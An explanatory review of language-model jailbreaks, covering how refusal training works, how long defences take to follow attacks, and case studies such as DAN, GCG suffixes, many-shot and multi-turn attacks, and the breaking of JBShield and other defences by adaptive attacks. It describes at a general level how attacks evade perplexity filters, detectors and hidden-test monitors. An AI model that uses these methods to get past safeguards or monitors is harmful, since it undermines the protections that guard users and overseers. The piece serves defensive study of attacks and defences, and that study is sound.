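# How quickly defences follow new jailbreaks, and how long safety training holds

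## What a jailbreak is, and which delays matter

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train their models to turn down certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers, but users keep finding wordings that get past this training. A developer may block a new wording within days or leave it working for months. A research paper with a defence may come out long after the wording has stopped working, or never. These delays differ in length and cause, so an estimate of how long safety training protects a model depends on which delay one measures.

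### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. At this stage the model can continue almost any text, harmful or not, and has no particular tendency to refuse. The developer then teaches it to refuse through safety training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

Safety training usually starts with supervised examples. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers, most of them ordinary, and mixes in some harmful requests paired with refusals. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer made up of words $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

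$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next word of the target, given the prompt and the words before it. Lowering the sum makes the target answer more likely. Surprisingly few refusals are enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a mix with about 5% refusals often produced safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The recipe for Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 2.1 million supervised examples. By the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), two of its safety datasets supply about 61,000 of them.

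Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. In the version with human feedback, workers compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the score. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's. The researchers had a model answer harmful prompts, criticise its answers against about ten written principles, and rewrite the answers, which they then used as training data. A model then compared pairs of answers against the same kind of principles, and those comparisons trained the preference model.

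A model's behaviour depends a good deal on what the score rewards. In earlier work by the same group, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and used the product $r = h \cdot s$ as the reward. An answer that clearly breaks the content policy has $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets a low reward because $h$ is low. Older OpenAI models had learned to either comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to intend, which worked on openly malicious prompts but was brittle when the user hid their intent.

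### What a jailbreak does to the result

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model more likely to help with a harmful request than to refuse it. It changes only the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safety training makes refusal likely on prompts that resemble the training examples, but doesn't guarantee it on others. A jailbreak may work because its wording is unfamiliar, or because another trained habit, such as following instructions, outweighs refusal. Models also refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" and traces such false refusals partly to stock refusal sentences in the training data, which encourage a model to rely on superficial cues.

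Many jailbreaks have two parts, which Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) call the exploit and the payload in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. The exploit is the text that defeats the safety training, and the payload is the harmful request. An exploit that works with a wide range of payloads is a universal jailbreak. Whoever finds one can post it for others to use with their own requests. A narrow jailbreak gets one specific behaviour out of the model and is much less useful to anyone else.

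### Protections inside the weights and around the model

Safety training is one of several safeguards, or protections against misuse. Most of the others are separate from the model's weights. A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations and can lead to an account ban. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a full set: a model trained to refuse, a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, a slower reasoning model that checks those messages, and review of accounts that are repeatedly flagged. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same prompt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls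 such layering defence-in-depth.

Piet and colleagues observe that retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often runs months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller and can be retrained faster. They tested a jailbreak detector on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. When trained only on the first month, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labelling, cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand.

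Companies use the same shortcut. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training an improved classifier, which by 30 June blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

### Two error rates

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets answered. False positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Suppose a tester wraps 200 harmful requests in the same attack and the model answers 30 of them, an attack success rate of 15%. The tester also sends 1,000 harmless requests, and the safeguard, a classifier, blocks 20 of them, a false positive rate of 2%. The developer then makes the classifier stricter. Now the attack gets only 6 of the 200 harmful requests answered (3%), but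 the classifier blocks 80 of the 1,000 harmless ones (8%). On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the stricter classifier would wrongly block 60,000 more requests each day.

A bad system can still score well on either refusing harmful prompts or answering harmless ones. The safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025) include 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all built to look like attacks. One model in the comparison refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused about 94% of the harmless ones. Another answered every harmless prompt but refused only 12.6% of the harmful ones.

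Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company also chooses to block some requests that are probably innocent so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Its biology classifier for Fable 5 started out very broad, and Anthropic spent several weeks after launch rewriting the rules to let benign uses through. The changes cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A block introduced quickly can therefore be too broad, and harmless users may wait much longer for a correction than the developer took to stop the attack.

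### The life of an attack

Seven events matter for measuring delay. The dates below belong to an invented attack.

| Event | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Private discovery | 3 March | Someone finds the jailbreak and shares it with a few friends, who use it |
| Public appearance | 24 March | One of them posts it on a forum |
| Report to the developer | 31 March | A reader of the forum reports it |
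| Deployed block | 9 April | The developer updates the classifier in its chat product |
| Last success | 14 May | The attack stops working on an older service that the update had missed |
| Defence paper | 20 August | Researchers publish the first defence against it |
| Defeat of the defence | 12 November | Other researchers publish an attack that beats this defence |

Five intervals come out of these events, though the last needs more than one attack.

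- **Patch lag** runs from the developer learning of the attack to a working block in the deployed product: 31 March to 9 April, or 9 days.
- **Exposure window** is the time during which some attackers know the attack and it still works: 3 March to 14 May, or 72 days.
- **Publication lag** runs from the first public appearance to the first paper with a defence: 24 March to 20 August, or 149 days.
- **Defence lifetime** runs from the defence's publication to the first published attack that defeats it: 20 August to 12 November, or 84 days.
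- **Attack half-life** is the time after which an attack has an even chance of having stopped working. If ten attacks appeared in public that spring and five of them had stopped working by their fortieth day, the half-life was about 40 days. The attack in the table lasted 51 days from its public appearance, so it outlived the typical one.

The developer in this story could truthfully report a fix in nine days, even though people who knew the attack could use it for ten weeks. For the first three of those weeks, only a small group had seen it. The order of events also varies. If a red-teamer, someone who attacks the system with permission, finds the jailbreak first and keeps it quiet until the fix, there may be a patch lag but no exposure window.

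Real cases are less clear-cut, as Fable 5 shows. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report. In an early statement, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, although Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis. It is therefore unclear exactly when the developer "learned of the attack". Counting from 12 June to the announcement of 30 June gives a patch lag of up to 18 days. But Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June, three days after its release, so no customer could have tried the technique on it for nearly all of that time, and the patch lag is a very poor measure of exposure in this case.

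### Why a fix and a published defence are different things

Research papers mostly can't record when attacks stopped working, because developers often repair a flaw without publishing how. During testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After what the system card calls "additional mitigations", the figure was 0%. The card describes neither the jailbreak nor the mitigations, and OpenAI reasonably kept a fuller internal report private, partly because its details could help attackers. Fixes like this don't appear in the literature, so a publication lag calculated for that attack could keep growing for years after the attack stopped working.

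Conversely, many published defences never reach a product. A paper only has to show that a method works on a test set. Piet and colleagues used archived prompts because privacy rules keep outsiders from seeing real providers' traffic. They also assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to evade it. Their results are good evidence that frequent retraining helps, but they don't show that it has ever protected users of a commercial chatbot.

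The two dates are sometimes close together. OpenAI's paper on the safety training of GPT-5 is dated 11 August 2025, four days after the company published the model's system card. But in that paper OpenAI was describing its own new method, not a response to a particular jailbreak.

### Three meanings of durable safety training

If calling safety training durable means that it holds against new prompts, tests with old prompts are weak evidence of durability. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time in a test that inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime. Eleven months later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6 with its own attacks, looking for new jailbreaks rather than reusing known ones. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within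 hours. The two results are not directly comparable, because the institute was attacking the whole system and had unusual help, including live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged.

Durable safety training can also mean training that survives further changes to the weights. A company may weaken a model's refusals by accident when retraining it for a new task; *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes retraining as the time when a model is most vulnerable. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so somebody may remove its refusals on purpose, and the developer has no classifier on that person's computer. There is reason to doubt that refusal is deeply rooted. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models. No method achieved all three of the study's goals, which were refusal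 that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and remains open to small corrections.

The remaining meaning is that protection carries over to the next version of the model, which isn't guaranteed because the developer trains each version anew. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, gave safe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. This was partly a trade-off, because it also became much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. The following version did better on a different test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This is a sensible precaution because an attack that stopped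 working on one version can work again on the next, which reopens its exposure window.

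## From attack paper to defence paper to broken defence

Publication lag is easier to measure from outside a company than patch lag, because preprint servers and journals date their papers. The day an attack first appeared in public is harder to establish. For several well-known families of jailbreak, a defence was published within weeks of the attack or in the same paper. Defences that survive an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defence and tries to beat it, are much rarer.

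### Role-play and the self-reminder

"Do Anything Now", or DAN, is a role-play prompt that asks ChatGPT to answer as a character without rules. It spread on Reddit in December 2022. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to 15 December and credits one user, but The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits a different user, a 22-year-old student who posted that month. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They reworded it, and by February 2023 they had a version called DAN 5.0. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company had blocked the prompt on purpose. Researchers later collected many such prompts from forums.

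A defence paper took much longer. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, tested a method that places the user's message between two short instructions telling ChatGPT to answer responsibly. They took 76 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat and kept 58 that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. All but one of the 58 used an invented persona, as DAN does. Combining them with ten harmful requests gave 580 test cases. The reminder cut the average attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. It did much less for Vicuna, an open-weight model whose makers had put little emphasis on safety training, because a reminder can only bring out refusals that the model has already learned. Vicuna's rate fell from 86.7% to 69.6%.

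The prompts that worked best against the reminder were very detailed, or told the model in advance to leave out warnings and mentions of its responsibilities. An attacker who knew about the defence could have started with prompts like these.

The journal received the manuscript on 19 May 2023, 155 days after the earlier of the two origin dates, and published it online on 12 December 2023, 362 days after that same date. The defence was already public as a preprint on Research Square, though the day of posting is uncertain. DAN's users had gone through at least five versions of their prompt before the journal received the manuscript.

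### Suffix attacks and perplexity filters

In late July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a jailbreak that a program could find automatically. The attack adds a string of characters, usually nonsense, after a harmful request. The program searches for this suffix on open-weight models, favouring strings that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The same suffix can work on many different requests, and often on models that the program never had access to. Suffixes found on small open models got harmful answers up to 84% of the time from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% from Google's PaLM-2, and 2.1% from Claude. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The attack is usually called GCG, after its search method, greedy coordinate gradient.

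The nonsense makes these suffixes easy to spot. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as unsure about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon, 2023) was the first paper to propose one against these suffixes, on 27 August, about a month after the attack. False positives were a problem from the start, and the paper reduced them with a small classifier that also used prompt length.

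In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard set of plain harmful requests, so that only the suffix would trigger the filter. Across five open models, at most 1% of the prompts with a suffix got through. But the filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a version that checked prompts in short sections. They considered this rate too high for a filter that blocks every prompt it flags, but thought the filter could be useful as one signal among several.

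Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which searched for a suffix that both worked and had low perplexity. The search rarely achieved both. They concluded that evading the filter could be hard even for an attacker who knew all about it, at least with the search methods of the time.

*AutoDAN* (October 2023) presented a search that produces readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, well below the median of 126 for normal user prompts. To bring the attack success rate below 60%, a perplexity filter would have had to block more than 90% of harmless prompts. Counting from the August paper, perplexity filtering had a defence lifetime of about two months.

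Later tests show the same pattern. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's, so filters tuned to GCG missed them. Llama Guard 3, an existing safety classifier, did much better when used to filter the model's answers, cutting the success rates of three kinds of suffix from between 54% and 77% to between 6% and 18%. Even if a suffix makes the prompt look innocent, the answer must contain harmful content to be useful to the attacker. But these suffixes weren't designed to evade an output filter, so the result doesn't show how well one would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

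### SmoothLLM

Another early defence exploited the suffixes' sensitivity to small changes. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing about 10% of the characters in a suffix could push its success rate below 1%. They first submitted the paper on 5 October 2023, about ten weeks after GCG. Their method makes $N$ copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and has the model answer all of them. If more than half of the answers are harmful, the system returns one of those; otherwise it returns one of the harmless answers, typically a refusal.

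Voting makes a moderately reliable defence much more reliable. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a randomly changed copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the whole system stops the attack is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.8$, one copy stops the attack 80% of the time, a vote among five copies stops it 94% of the time, and a vote among eleven 99%. Voting helps only if $\alpha$ is above one half, which it may not be for a readable attack, since such an attack can survive a few typing errors. If $\alpha = 0.3$, one copy stops the attack 30% of the time and a vote among five only 16%. The defence also needs one model answer per copy, and the random changes make ordinary answers somewhat worse.

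The current version of the paper reports near-zero success rates for two later suffix attacks, and resistance to versions of GCG adapted to the defence. This is a better test than using old suffixes alone, but it covers only one family of adaptive attacks. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) class SmoothLLM and perplexity filtering as defences that depend on the unnatural text of known attacks, and argue that fluent prompts can get around both.

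*SmoothLLM* came out in October 2023, six months before one of the later attacks it was tested against. That attack, *AmpleGCG* (April 2024), trains a model to produce suffixes and can adapt them to pass a perplexity filter. Robey and colleagues must have added the result against it in a revision, and they last revised their paper on 11 June 2024, so the lag for this attack was about two months at most.

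### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024, fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attack exploits long context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once), which had become much longer over the previous year. Anthropic published mitigations along with the attack, including one that checks and modifies the prompt before the model sees it, so there was no lag between publication of the attack and the defences.

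Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in the same month, starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, so that no single message looks alarming. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* appeared in August 2024. In September 2024 another group published Red Queen Guard, extra safety training aimed specifically at multi-turn attacks. The publication lag was therefore six months or less.

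Several newer attack papers also proposed a defence. *SQL Injection Jailbreak* (2024) introduced an attack that exploits how a model's input is assembled from parts, and proposed a countermeasure called Self-Reminder-Key. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on five open models. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar published a new attack, JB-GCG, together with a new defence.

Not every paper did this. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, 2026) describes a single prompt strategy that gets a model to write both the questions it would normally refuse and the answers to them. It worked on almost all the leading models tested, including Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The paper presents the attack as an unpatched vulnerability, and Guo hopes it will motivate others to find better protections.

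### The lags side by side

| Attack family | First public appearance | Defence paper | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 15 December 2022 | Self-reminder, journal version 12 December 2023 | 362 days; shorter to the preprint |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | Late July 2023 | Perplexity filter, 27 August 2023 | About 1 month |
| Suffixes written by a trained model (AmpleGCG) | April 2024 | SmoothLLM, revision of 11 June 2024 | At most about 2 months |
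| Many-shot | April 2024 | Same paper | 0 |
| Multi-turn (Crescendo) | April 2024 | Red Queen Guard, September 2024 | At most 6 months |
| SQL injection jailbreak | November 2024 | Same paper | 0 |
| Low-perplexity suffixes (logit-gap) | June 2025 | Same paper, using an existing filter | 0 |
| Involuntary jailbreak | 2025 or 2026 | None in the attack paper | Open |
| JB-GCG | May 2026 | Same paper | 0 |

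These are selected cases, mostly famous ones, not a random sample. The starting dates are probably late, especially for DAN, since people may have used an attack privately before anyone posted it. The end dates could also be late, because a less well-known paper may contain an earlier defence. Revisions could cause errors too, since a test that now appears in the same paper as the attack may have been missing from the first version.

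A zero in the last column means that the researchers waited to publish the attack until they had a defence to publish with it, possibly months after discovering the attack. A company that heard about the attack in the meantime may already have used a few examples to train a block against it.

Leaving out attacks that still have no defence makes the median lag too short. The eight completed lags in the table have a median of about two weeks, treating upper limits as exact values. Including the one attack that still has no defence, and counting its lag as the longest, raises the median to about a month. Neither median is a reliable estimate for jailbreaks in general. A representative sample would probably include many more attacks without a defence, since obscure attacks are less likely to attract a defence paper.

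The table supports the claim that some defence often appears quickly. It doesn't show how well the defences work, and most of these papers tested their methods mainly on attacks that already existed.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the broadest test of this kind. Their October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, reports breaking 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers.

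Ten of the twelve defences deal mainly with prompt injection, a related problem in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against the user. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. All of them worked in a loop, proposing an attack, scoring the result, and using the best attempts to make better ones:

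- **Gradient search** uses access to a model's internals to estimate which changes to the text will help. The researchers found it unreliable and used it only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes. The attacker had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test case, and saw the defended system's output after every try.
- **Evolutionary search** has one model write variations on the most promising attacks so far and another model criticise them.
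- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence the team picked the methods that seemed most likely to work. The success rates below are for the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
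| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | – | 96% and 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to interrupt harmful internal states | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, for models that act as agents | 2% | 96% |
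| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three separate detectors that screen text for attacks | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another detector, of similar design | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Near-zero miss rate | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | – | 76%; 95% with full knowledge |

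A dash means the table gives no separate figure. The rates can't be compared between rows, because the team used each original paper's own test where it could. For StruQ, for example, success meant getting the model to print a chosen phrase. But the overall result doesn't depend on small differences. MELON partly relies on secrecy. An attacker who knew nothing about its hidden test still succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had read the paper quickly found a way to behave harmlessly during the test.

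The human competition covered 40 prompt injection challenges against AI agents. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, and they earned more points for shorter attacks. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. This compares one program with hundreds of people, and a success by any one of them counted for the whole group. The result is good evidence that automated tests miss attacks that people can find, but it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

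The direct evidence on jailbreaks is narrower than it appears from the headline number, because it covers only two defences, neither of which was tested in the human competition. Still, adaptive attacks on those two succeeded at least 96% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Circuit Breakers had also been broken before. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work that reached a 100% success rate against it by manipulating the numerical form of the input inside the model. That attack requires access to the model's weights, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attacker used only text.

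Defence lifetime, as measured from publications, depends on how much effort people put into attacking a defence as well as on how good it is. Measured up to this study, MetaSecAlign, published in July 2025, would have a lifetime of three months, and Spotlighting, published in March 2024, would have one of nineteen. Spotlighting wasn't necessarily the stronger defence, because the same kind of search broke both in the same paper. The difference mostly reflects how long each had been around when a capable team attacked it.

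### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield, a defence from 2025, had an adaptive test in its original paper and still failed. It reads a model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes while processing a prompt. From sample prompts it derives two patterns, one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and one that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It then gives each new prompt a harmfulness score $s_t$ and a jailbreak score $s_j$, and flags the prompt only if

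$$s_t \ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad s_j \ge T_j,$$

where $T_t$ and $T_j$ are thresholds. A plain harmful request doesn't need flagging, since the model will usually refuse it anyway. The weakness is that an attacker only has to get one of the two scores below its threshold.

The original paper reported a 0% success rate for a version of GCG adapted to the defence. According to Derya and Sunar, it neither described that attack in detail nor released code for it. They built their own attacks and tested them on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests. An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time because JBShield caught almost everything. An attack that only lowered the harmfulness score reached 50%. The combination, JB-GCG, reached 53.4% in its best setting and averaged 46.2% over five settings. All of its suffixes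 still had a jailbreak score above the threshold, but this didn't matter because the harmfulness score had dropped.

These percentages leave out requests for which the search failed to produce a suffix. JB-GCG's best result was 53.4% of 88 requests, and the simpler attack's was 50% of 94, so each succeeded on 47 of the original 100. The combined attack therefore did no better than the simpler one, and most of its success came from the weakness in the two-threshold rule. JBShield also has a second component, which adjusts the hidden states when it detects a problem. JB-GCG succeeded against that component up to 30.7% of the time.

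JBShield's defence lifetime was between four and seventeen months, counting from 2025 to May 2026. But the weakness was there from the start, so anyone who found it privately could have used it earlier.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses 15 measurements taken from several layers of the model and several places in the prompt. Each measures how strongly the hidden state points in the direction associated with refusal. Ordinary requests, whether harmful or harmless, produce typical combinations of these numbers, and a successful suffix tends to produce an odd one. RTV measures the oddness as

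$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of 15 measurements, $\mu$ is their average over ordinary requests, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary together. Dividing by the normal variation means that a small deviation in a very stable measurement counts for more than the same deviation in a noisy one. If one picks a JB-GCG prompt and an ordinary prompt at random, RTV gives the attack the higher score about 99% of the time.

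The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a much more serious test than JBShield originally faced, and the result is encouraging. But RTV is now roughly where JBShield was in 2025, because its inventors also designed the hardest attack it has faced. The main tests also used only one small model.

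### Why fixed benchmarks overstate robustness

A benchmark that reuses old attacks measures something different from what an attacker can achieve. Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a given defence, $B$ the attacks in the benchmark, and $A$ all the attacks that someone could use. Then

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{a\in B}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in B}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}s(a).$$

A benchmark usually reports the average success rate across its attacks, but a determined attacker gets something closer to the maximum. Suppose a defence completely stops nine out of ten attacks in a benchmark and the tenth still works 60% of the time. The average is 6%, but an attacker will use the tenth. There may also be an attack outside the benchmark that works better than any of the ten.

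The gap is likely to be largest when the attacks come from tests on undefended models. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that such attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Their benchmark has 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and a public collection of jailbreak prompts to make results easier to reproduce. They also suggest that developers could train models on the collection. Both uses are reasonable, but a model trained on those prompts will do better on a test made from them without necessarily resisting other attacks.

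This is overfitting, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers test several versions of a defence on the benchmark and keep the one that scores best. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Famous jailbreaks make the problem worse. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that widely publicised styles dominate many collections, while less visible mechanisms, such as encoded text or combinations of instructions, may be under-represented. They propose classifying attacks by how they work, testing several variants of each, and comparing every result with how the system behaves without the attack. This should give a more balanced picture of known attacks, but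 the method doesn't cover multi-turn conversations and can still miss new attacks.

Scoring errors, unlike an incomplete set of attacks, can make a defence look weaker than it is. Most studies use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an automated attacker may learn to fool this judge instead of the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

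### What a breakable defence is still worth

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. They noted that attacks like GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers. In the setting they studied, GCG needed 513,000 model evaluations. Perplexity filters also continued to affect attackers after AutoDAN had beaten them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a "de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers and are useful as part of a larger system.

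RTV shows how large the effect could be. If the thirteenfold increase in compute applies to each attempt, and the success rate falls from 46% (JB-GCG's average against JBShield) to 7%, then each successful answer takes about $13\times 46/7$, or 85, times as much compute. Many people would give up or look for a model that is easier to jailbreak.

Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way cryptography is. Their study therefore shows that the defences can fail, but does not measure how much they would slow an attacker with an ordinary budget. The right standard depends on the harm. Making spam 85 times more expensive would prevent most of it, but a well-funded group might pay the extra cost for a single useful answer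 about a biological weapon.

The argument about attackers' effort also depends on whether they can share what they find. JB-GCG runs a new search for every request, so each user has to repeat the work. A universal jailbreak needs only one search, and if a thousand people use the result, even a thirteenfold increase in effort is small for each of them. Search methods are also becoming more efficient. *Logit-Gap Steering* describes its universal suffixes as needing little compute. Human attackers mainly spend hours of expert time, and $20,000 in prize money was enough to get people to beat all 40 challenges in the competition.

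## How jailbreaks are found and shared outside research papers

Most people who look for jailbreaks do it without prize money or a research job. They try prompts in an ordinary chat window and share the successful ones, often the same day, on Reddit, Discord or X. A research team studying the same weakness may take months to publish, partly because it runs checks that forum users skip. Jailbreaks found by users therefore tend to be public before anyone has measured how well they work.

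### The people and their habits

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. They started with the most active posters and asked each for more names. The group included research scientists, software developers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

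The usual motives were curiosity and fun. Several interviewees also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly, and one wanted to show the public that OpenAI didn't have its systems under control. Others liked the attention (one person's post reached about 100,000 people) or hoped someone would hire them. None admitted to wanting to cause harm. This is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, because the researchers recruited people who posted openly, which criminals have good reasons to avoid.

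An attack typically took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. The model answers within seconds, so the user knows at once whether a prompt has worked and can reword it if it hasn't. After a success, the user posts a screenshot. Readers then copy the prompt, insert their own requests, and post altered versions. Most interviewees kept no systematic record of their attempts, although many thought they should. Their methods went out of date quickly, and they saw developers block some of them from week to week. Specific techniques tended to fail sooner than the general strategy behind them.

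There was little difference between amateurs and professionals. One professional red-teamer said that the team had begun with academic methods, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months.

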